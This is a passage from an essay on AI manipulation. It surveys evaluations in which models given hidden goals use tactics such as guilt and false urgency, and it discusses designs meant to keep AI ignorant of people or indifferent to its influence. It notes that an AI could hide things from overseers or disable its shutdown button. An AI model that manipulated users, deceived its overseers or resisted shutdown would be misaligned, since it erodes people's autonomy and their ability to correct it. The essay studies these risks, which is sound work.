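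Byrnes answered with the example of someone who has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater before going out. The hottest setting on the dryer would shrink it. Nobody solves this by deleting their wish to look nice. Byrnes thinks this is because the wish stays at the back of the mind, not because one part of the mind respects another. Wentworth replied that people often get caught up in a small task and forget what it was for, even when their thinking basically works.

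Even if Wentworth is right, the solution may not work between separate agents. The parts of one mind serve the same overall goals, which can determine what counts as interference, but the adviser and her customer don't share such goals.

Abram Demski, also an alignment researcher, would rather ask which changes of mind are legitimate. The idea builds on a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, that people should normally trust their own future opinions. If *P* is someone's probability for a claim *A* today and *P*′ is their probability for it tomorrow, the principle is

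*P*(*A*, given that *P*′(*A*) = *x*) = *x*

Under the reflection principle, someone who learns that they will be 80% sure of a claim tomorrow should be 80% sure of it today. There are exceptions, such as when they expect to be drunk or gaslit by then. Demski calls a change of mind legitimate if it fits the principle. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in what they want as legitimate.

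In the shoe shop, we can ask whether the man would trust his later opinion if he knew beforehand how the conversation would go. He would if he was going to learn which pairs let in water, but not if he was going to hear about a made-up fashion or give in after an hour of pestering. He probably wouldn't mind about the birthday present. This test handles our cases better than most of the definitions do. It also relies on his view beforehand, which matters because, as Byrnes notes, people who have been successfully brainwashed are happy about it afterwards.

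But Demski's approach depends on people's present standards, which can be bad. Members of a cult may distrust any opinion they would form by talking to outsiders. The approach also doesn't settle whether the adviser should start with durability or comfort, since the man might trust himself either way. Demski expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complicated as human values, and accepts that seeing others as agents in this way makes sense only to a mind with limited powers of thought. Byrnes finds "legitimate" a more helpful word than "not manipulated", but doesn't think it gives an exact definition.

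Perhaps we don't need a definition of manipulation. Another reader of Byrnes's post thinks that telling manipulation from help takes judgement, and that people can judge well enough to get a future they like a lot, if not the best possible one. Medical ethics committees already judge whether a patient's consent was free, although philosophers can't agree on a definition. Kenton and colleagues suggest that someone outside a conversation could judge whether an AI's messages were manipulative, since the AI would have had no chance to manipulate that person during the conversation.

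Byrnes worries that an AI could gradually change the judges too, by shifting the culture they get their standards from. Outside judges would do little to prevent this, because they live in the same culture. Human judgement therefore seems good enough for single conversations, and for systems with little effect on society's standards. It offers much less protection against a very capable system that talks to nearly everyone and has a strong goal of its own.

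### Whether more capable models manipulate more

If Byrnes is right, we might expect AI systems to manipulate people more as they become more capable. Researchers have begun to measure how often current models do it.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. The researchers divided them into three groups:

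- One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- Another talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no instructions to use these tactics. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- The rest read cards that favoured one side.

In the policy conversations, an AI judge looked for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. A hidden goal was therefore enough to produce some manipulative language, even when the model was told not to deceive. Some of the 8.8% may be harmless, since a fair warning about a real danger can also be an appeal to fear.

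Using more of these tactics didn't reliably make the model more successful. On public policy, both versions of the model were more persuasive than the cards, with no clear difference between the two. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, but not at reversing their views or getting them to stake money. Supplements were the only topic on which it was better at reversing views. Across conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while maligning other groups was associated with more. This fits Shen and colleagues' finding that manipulative language is a poor guide to how much a chatbot influences people.

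Akbulut and colleagues tested only one model, so their results don't show whether more capable models manipulate more. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models in 1,000 invented situations, such as advising someone close to retirement on where to put their pension. In each, the model talked for four turns with a user simulated by GPT-4o, an older model. GPT-4o also scored all 13,000 conversations from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative tactics.

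Four models averaged more than 30 points out of 150, clearly more than the other nine. All four were among the top five of the tested models that had a score on the Arena leaderboard, a general ranking based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers.

| Model | Arena score | Averaged over 30 for manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1492 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 1468 | No |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1462 | Yes |
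| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1448 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1424 | Yes |

GPT-5.4's result suggests that a model can be very capable without being especially manipulative, perhaps because of how OpenAI trained it. Instructions can also affect how manipulative a model is. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect users' autonomy, its scores for encouraging dependence and for emotional blackmail fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points out of 10. When they told it to prioritise a particular outcome, such as steering the user to one option, the scores rose by 0.70 and 0.36. Neither set of instructions made much difference to how well GPT-5.4's simulated users kept to their own judgement.

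The link with capability may not mean much, for several reasons. Every model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and had to plan how to reach the goal. More capable models tend to follow instructions better, so they may have scored higher for that reason alone. The judge also read each model's private planning, which could raise the score of a model that spelled out its strategy. The judge was told not to give zeros lightly and to count tactics as slight as one unnecessary sentence of sympathy. People also rated 1,680 of the conversations, and their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.459, so the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in theirs.

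The simulated users had instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when a model played on their weaknesses, so their reactions are weak evidence of how real people would respond. Because every model had a description of those weaknesses, we also can't tell whether having it made the models more manipulative. Researchers could find out by running the same situations with and without the description.

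## Restricting what an agent may know about others

If a description of a user's weaknesses does make AI models more manipulative, developers could leave it out. Some alignment researchers would go much further and build systems that know as little as possible about people in general. Lawmakers have tried the milder step of limiting what organizations may collect or infer about individuals.

### The transit plan

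*Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post by alignment researchers Kumar and Garrabrant, makes the best-known case for restricting what an AI system knows about people. A human model is the part of an AI system's knowledge that represents how people think, judge and choose. Most proposals for safe AI rely on such a model to learn what people want.

Suppose we want a powerful AI to design the mass transit system for a new city. We aren't sure it is safe, so we first run it on data from an imaginary city, and then on data from stranger ones. The plans look sensible, and the AI supports them with arguments and figures. Should we now give it the real city's data?

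Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether we can trust a plan that looks good depends on whether the AI models people. If it knows only about trains, roads and timetables, it can't aim at our approval, so a plan that looks good to us probably is good. If it models people, it can learn what looks good to us as well as what is good, and a bad plan that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one. They compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material, so that a higher score is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

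Some made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose an AI with no human model produces 100 plans, of which 40 are good, and the judges approve 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. A second AI is no better at planning transit but has learned what the judges like, so they approve 60% of its bad plans. A third has learned what the judges like and also understands passengers well enough to make 90 of its 100 plans good.

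| What the AI knows about people | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Approved plans that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 86% |
| What judges like | 36 of 40 | 36 of 60 | 50% |
| What judges like and passengers need | 81 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 93% |

The judges' approval is much weaker evidence that a plan is good when the AI has learned only how to please them. But the AI's model of humans may also improve its plans, and then the judges could be right to trust those plans more. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument is strongest where understanding people does little to improve the AI's work.

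Even if the AI has no human model, its judges can fool themselves. If they reject every plan in which they find a fault and adjust the AI until they find none, they will tend to keep versions whose faults they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the pressure that arises when the AI has a human model, because it acts only when people review the results and not throughout the AI's search for a plan.

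They also argue that a faulty system does worse harm if it understands people. Suppose a programming error reverses an AI's goal, so that it seeks what it should avoid. An AI meant to solve puzzles would fail at them, but one meant to give people what they want might pursue whatever they most want to avoid. A system that cares about people's welfare could also be coerced by threats to hurt them. And a system hiding something from its makers would hide it better if it could predict what they would overlook.

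Restricting what an agent knows about people protects them less against harms that take little understanding, such as the gunman's threat to Petrov. A faulty AI in charge of a power grid could kill many people without knowing anything about them.

### Whether modelling people is close to manipulating them

Kumar and Garrabrant add that modelling people is very close to manipulating them "in design space", meaning that a small change to a system that models people could produce one that manipulates them.

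A reader objected that this sounded like magical thinking, and imagined a data scientist at a police department who wants to predict which crimes detectives will solve, so that the detectives can concentrate on those. The reader argued that nobody would oppose this project on the grounds that a program that predicts which crimes go unsolved is too close to one that plans the perfect crime.

The objection holds for a simple statistical model, which has no goal and only outputs a number. To turn it into a criminal, someone would have to add almost everything needed to act on what it knows. But an AI agent that already has a goal and can send messages and spend money may lack only knowledge of people. How close a system is to a criminal therefore depends on what else it can do, which the phrase "design space" leaves out.

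Garrabrant later gave a better version of the argument in a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. He said his concern was that an overseer would find it hard to tell modelling people from manipulating them, not that a system that models people is likely to start manipulating them spontaneously. He thinks that with enough work we might learn to look inside an AI and see whether it is thinking about physics or about people, but he sees no hope of telling whether an AI that is thinking about people is trying to help or manipulate them. It might therefore be easier to forbid all thinking about people than to forbid only the manipulative kind. Shah is more optimistic about oversight, but agreed that it gets harder as the permitted behaviour gets closer to manipulation.

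### Designs for an AI that doesn't think about people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field, proposed an AI that may model minds only in a few approved ways. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes how such an AI could still be extremely good at understanding material objects and technology. The name refers to behaviourist psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who worked when scientists thought it disreputable to discuss what goes on inside the mind. The restriction is supposed to make it harder for the AI to manipulate its programmers, and to stop it from simulating people in such detail that the simulations could themselves suffer.

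To follow the rule, the AI would need to reliably detect whenever it began to model a person, even indirectly by modeling one of the many things people affect. A forecast of electricity demand, for instance, is partly a forecast of when people will cook dinner. Human monitors could approve each new topic instead, but Arbital points out that they would struggle to keep up if the AI requested a new one every second.

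A commenter on the article doubts that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety, and argues that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, it has a deep flaw that will probably cause trouble in another way. That is a good reason not to rely on ignorance alone. But engineers often add a second safeguard in case the first has a fault they haven't found, and Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about bugs supports using ignorance as a second safeguard.

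Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, described a simpler design in 2020. Developers would train an AI only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its reasoning to check that it never thinks about anything else. Such an AI could still be very valuable, since problems like protein folding hardly involve people. Hubinger pointed out that the AI might get round the restriction by building another system that does think about people. He also worried that it would speed up technology in general, including AI development, but couldn't help anyone make the resulting AI share human values.

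Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, has considered hiding information about people for a narrower purpose. An AI that people train to answer questions might learn to give the answers a person would give, even when it could give more accurate ones, and its trainers might not notice. If the AI had too little information about people to predict their answers, it might learn to answer honestly more easily.

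Christiano decided against the idea in 2021. Anything people make contains clues about how they think, and the training questions and answers would teach the AI how people describe the world. The method also depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working things out. He compared this to "security through obscurity", the practice of protecting a computer system by hoping attackers won't discover how it works. He would return to the idea only if other approaches failed.

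Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that information about people can leak into an AI's training even when the aim is to keep it out. Even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them, and a transit system is for people, so it is hard to specify the task without describing them at all. They suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video.

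Kumar and Garrabrant also admit that it isn't obvious how to use an AI that doesn't model people. Even if it could prove any theorem or build anything atom by atom, someone would still have to turn what people want into problems that don't mention people, and a mistake at that stage could be disastrous. They don't regard their case as decisive, but they conclude that designers should either model people very well or not at all, and should choose early.

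### What overseers give away

Shah disagreed with Garrabrant mainly about human oversight. People can train a physics AI by scoring only its answers, or they can also give feedback on how it reached them. Feedback on its reasoning may catch bad habits early, but it also shows the AI how its overseers think. If they score only its answers, the AI learns less about them, but it may use alien methods that nobody understands.

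Shah initially thought that how much an AI learns about people depends mostly on its task, not on who trains it. He later accepted that feedback on reasoning matters too. He guessed that this feedback might give a physics AI ten times as much information about people, though he said he had made up that number. He guessed it would add only about 1% for an AI in sales or marketing, which has to understand customers anyway.

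Keeping an AI ignorant of people can mean giving up some ability to correct its reasoning. Garrabrant and Shah agreed that these are different kinds of risk and that nobody can yet say which is greater. Garrabrant wants more work on AI without human models, partly because so few people have tried it. Shah thinks training with human oversight is over a hundred times more likely to succeed. They seem to disagree mostly because they have different expectations of how well people can check an AI's reasoning. If overseers could reliably spot manipulation, there would be much less need to keep an AI ignorant.

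### Whether ignorance lasts

Developers who want a large language model not to know something can filter it out of the training text, or train the model on everything and then try to make it forget, which researchers call unlearning. Most experiments have tested this on knowledge of biology or medicine rather than knowledge of people, but they give an idea of how long a model can stay ignorant.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models from scratch to know little about biological threats. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did no better than chance on one of two kinds of test about biological threats, but they did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

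O'Brien and colleagues next tried to teach the models the missing material, using 10,000 further training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone who can run 100 could probably run more. They think an attacker's main obstacle may be finding good material. The documents and test questions they used had cost an earlier team over $200,000 to produce.

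Later work has made filtering more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one thirtieth. On multiple-choice exams, the model trained without the medical words and phrases did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical questions, and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The effect grew with model size, although the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models.

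Unlearning has done much worse. Rathi and Radford report that current methods fail after a few steps of retraining, apparently because models don't store knowledge in a way that lets one subject be removed cleanly. Intervening earlier works better. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training text and also repeatedly pushed the model to get worse at medical text while it was still learning everything else. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

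These results show that a model can stay ignorant of a specialized subject for some time, but keeping one ignorant of people would be much harder. A filter has to find the text it should remove, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes accurate labelling on this scale as a critical challenge even for narrower topics. Only a small share of documents contain facts about dangerous pathogens. A filter for knowledge of people would have to remove most written text, because novels, reviews and complaints all show how people think.

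O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from few documents, but not for general tendencies. They noticed that models trained without toxic text were not reliably harder to turn toxic. Knowledge of people includes both precise facts, such as the name of someone's employer, and general tendencies, such as a sense that flattery works, which could come from almost any story.

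Filtered models can also use information they receive later. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models answered questions about biological threats well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of such material prevented this, but the safeguard failed when the researchers also retrained the model. Information about people would reach a filtered model without any attack, because users supply it whenever they talk about themselves.

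A model may also infer what the filter removed. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, although no training document had named it. This ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models, but an AI meant to have no knowledge of people would encounter far more clues than this model did.

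It may not be possible to remove a model's understanding of minds without damaging its other abilities. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) found that disturbing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters significantly changed its theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or feel. In some models, this also impaired language understanding. The two abilities may depend on some of the same mechanisms, since both require keeping track of context.

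### Laws about personal data

Some developers already remove facts about particular people from training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sensitive personal information from all the text used in the model's main training stage. This protects individuals' privacy but doesn't change what the model knows about people in general.

The law also mostly concerns individuals. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to hold no more personal data than they need for their purpose, a principle called data minimization. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this principle bars a social network from using all the data it has about people for targeted advertising without limits on the data's age or type. But the principle permits whatever data the purpose requires, and a company that sells personal advice can argue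 that it needs a great deal.

The EU's AI Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads this ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. On that reading, an employer could still use software that guesses from workers' emails how unhappy they are, unless another law prevented it.

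Limits on collecting data are less effective if software can infer the data that wasn't collected. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) tested whether language models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit posts. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer 95% of the time. The models cost about a hundredth as much as people doing the same task and took far less time. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) adds that the test used 520 profiles and eight traits, including occupation and relationship status. It points out that people can make such inferences too, so the risk already existed and the models mainly make the inferences cheaper and faster.

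Anonymizing the posts did not protect their writers. Anonymization tools usually remove names of people and places, but *Beyond PII* (2025) explains that they do little about indirect clues. A post that mentions a unique landmark reveals the city even if the city's name has been removed.

People also reveal things about themselves without writing anything. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested how well a model could infer facts about people from the advertisements they had seen online. The model picked the right age bracket 41% of the time, compared with 21% for always guessing the most common bracket in the census, and its average error was less than one bracket. It was better than human judges at inferring education and employment, but both had trouble with income.

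*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that such inferences are also central to personalization, so banning them all would make agents less useful. A tutor, for example, needs to infer what a pupil has misunderstood to teach well. Limits on data can also hurt the people they are meant to protect, as some did in Dubé and Misra's pricing simulations.

Data laws probably do little to limit persuasion. Facts about the individual added little to persuasion in the experiments, and no privacy law covers knowledge of how people in general respond. These laws may be more effective where a single fact about a person gives someone power over them, such as a secret that a blackmailer could reveal or a forecast that an employee is about to resign.

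### Which systems could stay ignorant

Armstrong, as we saw, calls it foolish to limit what an AI knows about people. That seems right for his butler, which couldn't serve Petrov well without such knowledge, but wrong for a program that predicts protein shapes or plays Go, since knowing about people would hardly make it better at either.

Developers can keep narrow tools like these from learning about people with almost no extra effort, since they only have to avoid adding human data that the task doesn't need. Even Shah, who would not put resources into research on AI without human models, favours steering AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. A narrow tool won't manipulate anyone itself, though a person who understands people can still use it to do harm.

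A general assistant can't be ignorant of people in this way. It learns language from people's writing, and it has to work out what users mean when their requests are unclear. Its developer can still limit what it knows about each user by keeping no profile, deleting old conversations or giving it only the information a task requires. A homework assistant needs to know which fractions a pupil gets wrong, but not whether her parents are divorcing. These limits reduce the information that the developer, or anyone who steals the data, could later use against her. The assistant can still learn a lot about her in a single conversation.

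A system far more capable than humans probably wouldn't stay ignorant of people, even if it started out that way. Byrnes argues that almost any goal, such as earning money, gives a capable agent a reason to learn how to influence people. If its designers had switched off the part that handles manipulation, it would use its general ability to learn to develop a replacement, just as it would learn to repair a newly invented machine. Carefully chosen training data might delay this, but Byrnes thinks it would be hard to keep information about people from leaking in, and he doesn't know what important task an AI trained this way could do. He thinks working on the AI's goals is more promising.

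Shah thinks that keeping an AI ignorant of people would mostly work for systems somewhat more intelligent than they are, because deceiving people successfully requires a model of them. He is much more afraid of relying on it for systems that are far more intelligent. An AI that wanted more resources would have a reason to study the world, including the people in it, and might learn enough to turn on them very quickly. Garrabrant agrees that nobody should use the approach forever, since at some point people's values have to shape what powerful AI does. A system that learned about people on its own would also have no training in how to treat them.

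## Accepting influence and constraining how it is used

Armstrong and Gorman would have an AI system give no weight to its effects on people's decisions, rather than keep it ignorant of people. Armstrong wrote in *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* that defining this kind of indifference exactly would be important, and several researchers have tried to do so.

### A butler that ignores one of its effects

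Suppose the butler earns points for how much Petrov enjoys his breakfast, 4 for porridge and 6 for eggs. It earns another 10 if the day ends peacefully, which happens only if Petrov stays silent. We can draw this as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use such diagrams to find out which things an agent could have an incentive to observe or control. Two paths lead from the butler's choice to its score:

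- breakfast → enjoyment → score
- breakfast → Petrov's decision → score

An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to its score. The second path may therefore give the butler a reason to control what Petrov decides. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training an agent as if that path did not exist.

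Let *U*(*b*, *d*) be the butler's score if it serves breakfast *b* and Petrov makes decision *d*. As before, *D*(*b*) is the decision that follows breakfast *b*. An ordinary butler picks the breakfast with the highest

*U*(*b*, *D*(*b*))

A butler with a path-specific objective picks the one with the highest

*U*(*b*, *D*(*b*₀))

where *b*₀ is a default breakfast, such as the one on the weekly menu. The butler works out what Petrov would decide after the default breakfast and treats that decision as settled, whatever it is about to serve. If the default is porridge, the scores are:

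| | Ordinary score | Score with the path cut |
|---|---|---|
| Porridge | 4 + 10 = 14 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| Eggs | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6 + 10 = 16 |

The ordinary butler serves porridge and the indifferent one serves eggs. If eggs were the default, the indifferent butler would score 4 for porridge and 6 for eggs, so it would still serve eggs.

This removes the last of the five links between knowing about Petrov and controlling him. The butler still knows what each breakfast would do, controls the menu and scores more on peaceful days, but it doesn't choose the breakfast for its effect on Petrov's decision, and the result is a nuclear war.

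### When ignoring an effect is safe

Farquhar and colleagues intend their method for what they call delicate parts of the world, where it is hard to say what we want and deliberate interference can easily do harm. People's political beliefs are an example. Few of us would trust a company to specify which beliefs its software should encourage, so it seems better to give the software no reason to encourage any. Petrov's decision is different because we know which outcome we want.

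They add a third condition, stability, which means that side effects are unlikely to be bad. They compare a delicate but stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who presses the right spots but stays shut if people fumble with it or even use it as a mallet.

In one test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as fixed, ignoring what it could gain by pushing them, and goes the long way. It has no goal of keeping people out of the river, though, so if the person ends up there anyway, even because the agent pushed them by accident, it takes the short path.

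Another test used a simulated website that recommends articles. The ordinary system gradually made its users' tastes more predictable. Path-specific objectives slowed this change but didn't stop it, and they didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat. Accurate recommendations changed them more because they repeatedly showed users the same topics.

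Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, had identified a similar weakness. An agent can systematically influence something it has no incentive to control, if that thing correlates with its score. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who happens to find radicalizing articles the most interesting. A recommender whose only goal is to interest this user will radicalize them without aiming to.

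Side effects like this probably matter more as systems become more capable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people meet influences from many directions and can think critically. Their argument is less reassuring if a single system talks to nearly everyone and happens to push them all the same way.

The score that such an agent should maximize is also hard to work out, because it combines things that never happen together, such as a breakfast of eggs and the decision that would have followed porridge. Experiments alone can't measure it except in simple one-step cases, so engineers need a simulation or extra assumptions.

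An indifferent butler can also be badly prepared. Suppose it must decide before breakfast whether to pack Petrov a bag, which he will need only if he reports an attack and his superiors summon him. If porridge is the default, the butler plans as though Petrov will stay silent, so it serves eggs and leaves the bag unpacked, even though it knows that eggs will make him report.

*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalized an earlier version of the idea, which came from Chris Olah. One aim was to stop an AI from rewriting the program that calculates its reward. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that an AI that ignores the effects of its shutdown button may also ignore signs that someone is about to press it. We would rather the AI saw the shutdown coming and limited any damage, without trying to cause or prevent the shutdown.

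### Explaining without caring

Byrnes thinks that indifference fits our intuitions about manipulation quite well. But he rejects it in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* because he most wants advanced AI to discover important and unfamiliar truths, especially about making AI safe, and explain them to us. A good explainer notices where people are confused and thinks about how to clear up the confusion. An AI that didn't care what we believed afterwards would be unhelpful, or impossible to understand.

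We could answer that an AI can care whether people understand without caring what they then decide. Suppose a doctor can explain a drug in three ways, and knows how patients respond to each. (The figures are invented.)

| Explanation | Patients who understand it | Patients who take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% |
| B | 90% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 95% |

A doctor who wants patients to take the drug chooses C, while one who cares only whether they understand it chooses A or B, even though she knows that either will affect what they do. So someone can care about explaining something well and still be indifferent to what the listener decides.

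Byrnes replies that beliefs and desires are entangled, and the choice between A and B shows why this matters. The doctor can avoid steering the patient by tossing a coin, but the coin may then settle what the patient does. Someone also has to judge whether the patient has understood. If an AI counts people as understanding only when they agree with it, it again has a reason to control their conclusions. People who are much less able than the AI may not know whether they have understood an argument or merely found it convincing.

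Klenk describes manipulation as carelessness about reasons. The doctor who cares only about understanding is not manipulative in this sense, but an agent can be indifferent to one effect while pursuing another. In their test, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' tastes as delicate but not their loyalty to the website, because they thought it fine for a system to earn loyalty through good service. A recommender could therefore be indifferent to people's tastes and still try to keep them coming back by any means that works, which would be manipulation on Klenk's account.

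### Which of a person's wishes to serve

An AI that serves people has to act on some of their wishes, and its actions may change those wishes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving a person several possible states of mind and having them evaluate the AI's actions differently in each.

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some anyway, it loses 100 points, but he becomes a conspiracy theorist and the AI gains 100 points each time it shows him more. An AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

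In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, the greatest ambition of a man named Derek is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but he would then find that he hated the life of a poet.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals that designers could give an AI for people like Bob and Derek, and find a problem with each.

| The AI tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
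|---|---|
| People's wishes at each moment | It converts Bob |
| The wishes they end up with | It has even more freedom to change their wishes |
| The wishes they started with | It can stop them from changing their minds |
| The wishes they would have had without it | It can still push Derek into poetry |
| Their wishes at each moment, but only in ways that leave those wishes to develop as they would have without it | It may be able to do almost nothing |
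| Their wishes right now, ignoring the future | It gives them clickbait |
| The wishes its designers consider correct | The designers have to choose, and the AI can still change people's wishes for the worse |
| Every set of wishes they might come to have, at least as well as doing nothing would | Often it can only do nothing |

They consider Farquhar and colleagues' method similar to serving the wishes people would have had without the AI. Without the AI, Derek would go on wanting to be a poet. An AI that serves this wish has no incentive to change what he wants, but it encourages him to write poetry, which makes him miserable.

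Some systems in use have goals similar to the riskier ones in the table. Recommenders that maximize clicks over time serve the wishes people have at each moment. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished replies come close to serving the wishes people end up with, which may help explain why they flatter users.

The examples are simple, so they show that each goal can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows people's preferences and how those preferences will change. That makes their result more worrying, since even an AI with this knowledge wouldn't know which preferences to serve.

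Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe good influence. Suppose a child hates piano lessons at first and comes to love them. The numbers could be exactly the same as Bob's, but many people would approve. So we can't write a rule that separates acceptable from unacceptable influence using only the numbers. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

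Engineers could at least check whether a system is pushing people towards wishes that are easy to satisfy. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* suggests changing how many points the system earns for satisfying different wishes. For example, if a butler starts earning double points for pleasing people who like eggs, the number of people who like eggs will rise if the butler can influence tastes and stay the same if it can't. But the check misses a system that makes people agree to anything it suggests, because such people are useful to it however it earns its points.

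### Rewarding an AI for giving people power

An AI might avoid choosing among people's wishes by trying to increase what they are able to do, whatever they want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give an AI this goal. For each goal *g* that a person might have, the AI estimates the probability *V*(*g*) that the person would achieve it if they tried. With the settings they used in their experiment, the person's power is

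log₂ of the sum of *V*(*g*)² over all goals

Someone who can certainly reach any of four rooms has a power of log₂ 4, or 2. If the AI unlocks a door to four more rooms, their power rises to log₂ 8, or 3. If they can reach each of the eight rooms only half the time, each room contributes (½)² = ¼ to the sum, so their power is log₂ (8 × ¼) = log₂ 2, or 1. Squaring the probabilities makes the AI prefer a few reliable options to many unreliable ones.

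Heitzig and Potham combine measures of different people's power in a way that protects those who have little. Under their method, if one person goes from two guaranteed options to one, no gain to someone who already has at least two can make up for the loss.

They tested the idea in a small simulated world where a locked door stood between a person and the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. Their analysis of simple cases also suggests that such an AI would sometimes ask people to confirm an order. In a case where people make mistakes 10% of the time, it asks twice before obeying.

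This changes the fourth link, the aim. The AI wants people to be able to get what they choose, and has no preference about what that is. It still needs to know how they make decisions and can still have a reason to steer them. If Petrov reports an attack and starts a war, he destroys nearly everyone else's options, so a butler with this goal would probably serve porridge. Many people would be glad of that, but the AI could use the same reasoning to steer anyone whose choices reduced other people's power.

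Heitzig and Potham warn of several other problems:

- The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if they would achieve more that way.
- It might gain more power than people do, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.
- It would usually disable a button that destroys it, and might disable its pause button if it thought itself very useful.

Their measure also counts options that people have only because the AI allows them. A slave with an easygoing master could score well, although Pettit would call the slave dominated. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it might later act at random, or even try to reduce people's power. It would then have a reason to make people less dependent on it. This helps only if the AI can leave people with abilities they would still have after such a change, which becomes harder as it grows more capable than they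 are.

### Telling people what one knows

An agent can also keep its aim and be open about it. One reader of Armstrong's post imagined the butler telling Petrov how porridge would affect him. This weakens the second link, prediction, because *D*(porridge) may change once Petrov knows about the effect. The same reader noted that explanation has limits when an AI is much more intelligent than the person.

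A very capable butler could also predict how Petrov would react to the explanation. Even if it was always honest, it might know which true facts would keep him silent, so being open with him would give it another way to steer him.

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, proposes rules for smart glasses that can show wearers lifelike virtual salespeople. These characters would have to look different from real people, announce when they were promoting something and name the sponsor. The rules would let wearers know about the promotion but wouldn't stop it. Such announcements may not weaken good arguments, since a similar warning made no detectable difference in the conversations about conspiracy theories.

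### Exposing tactics

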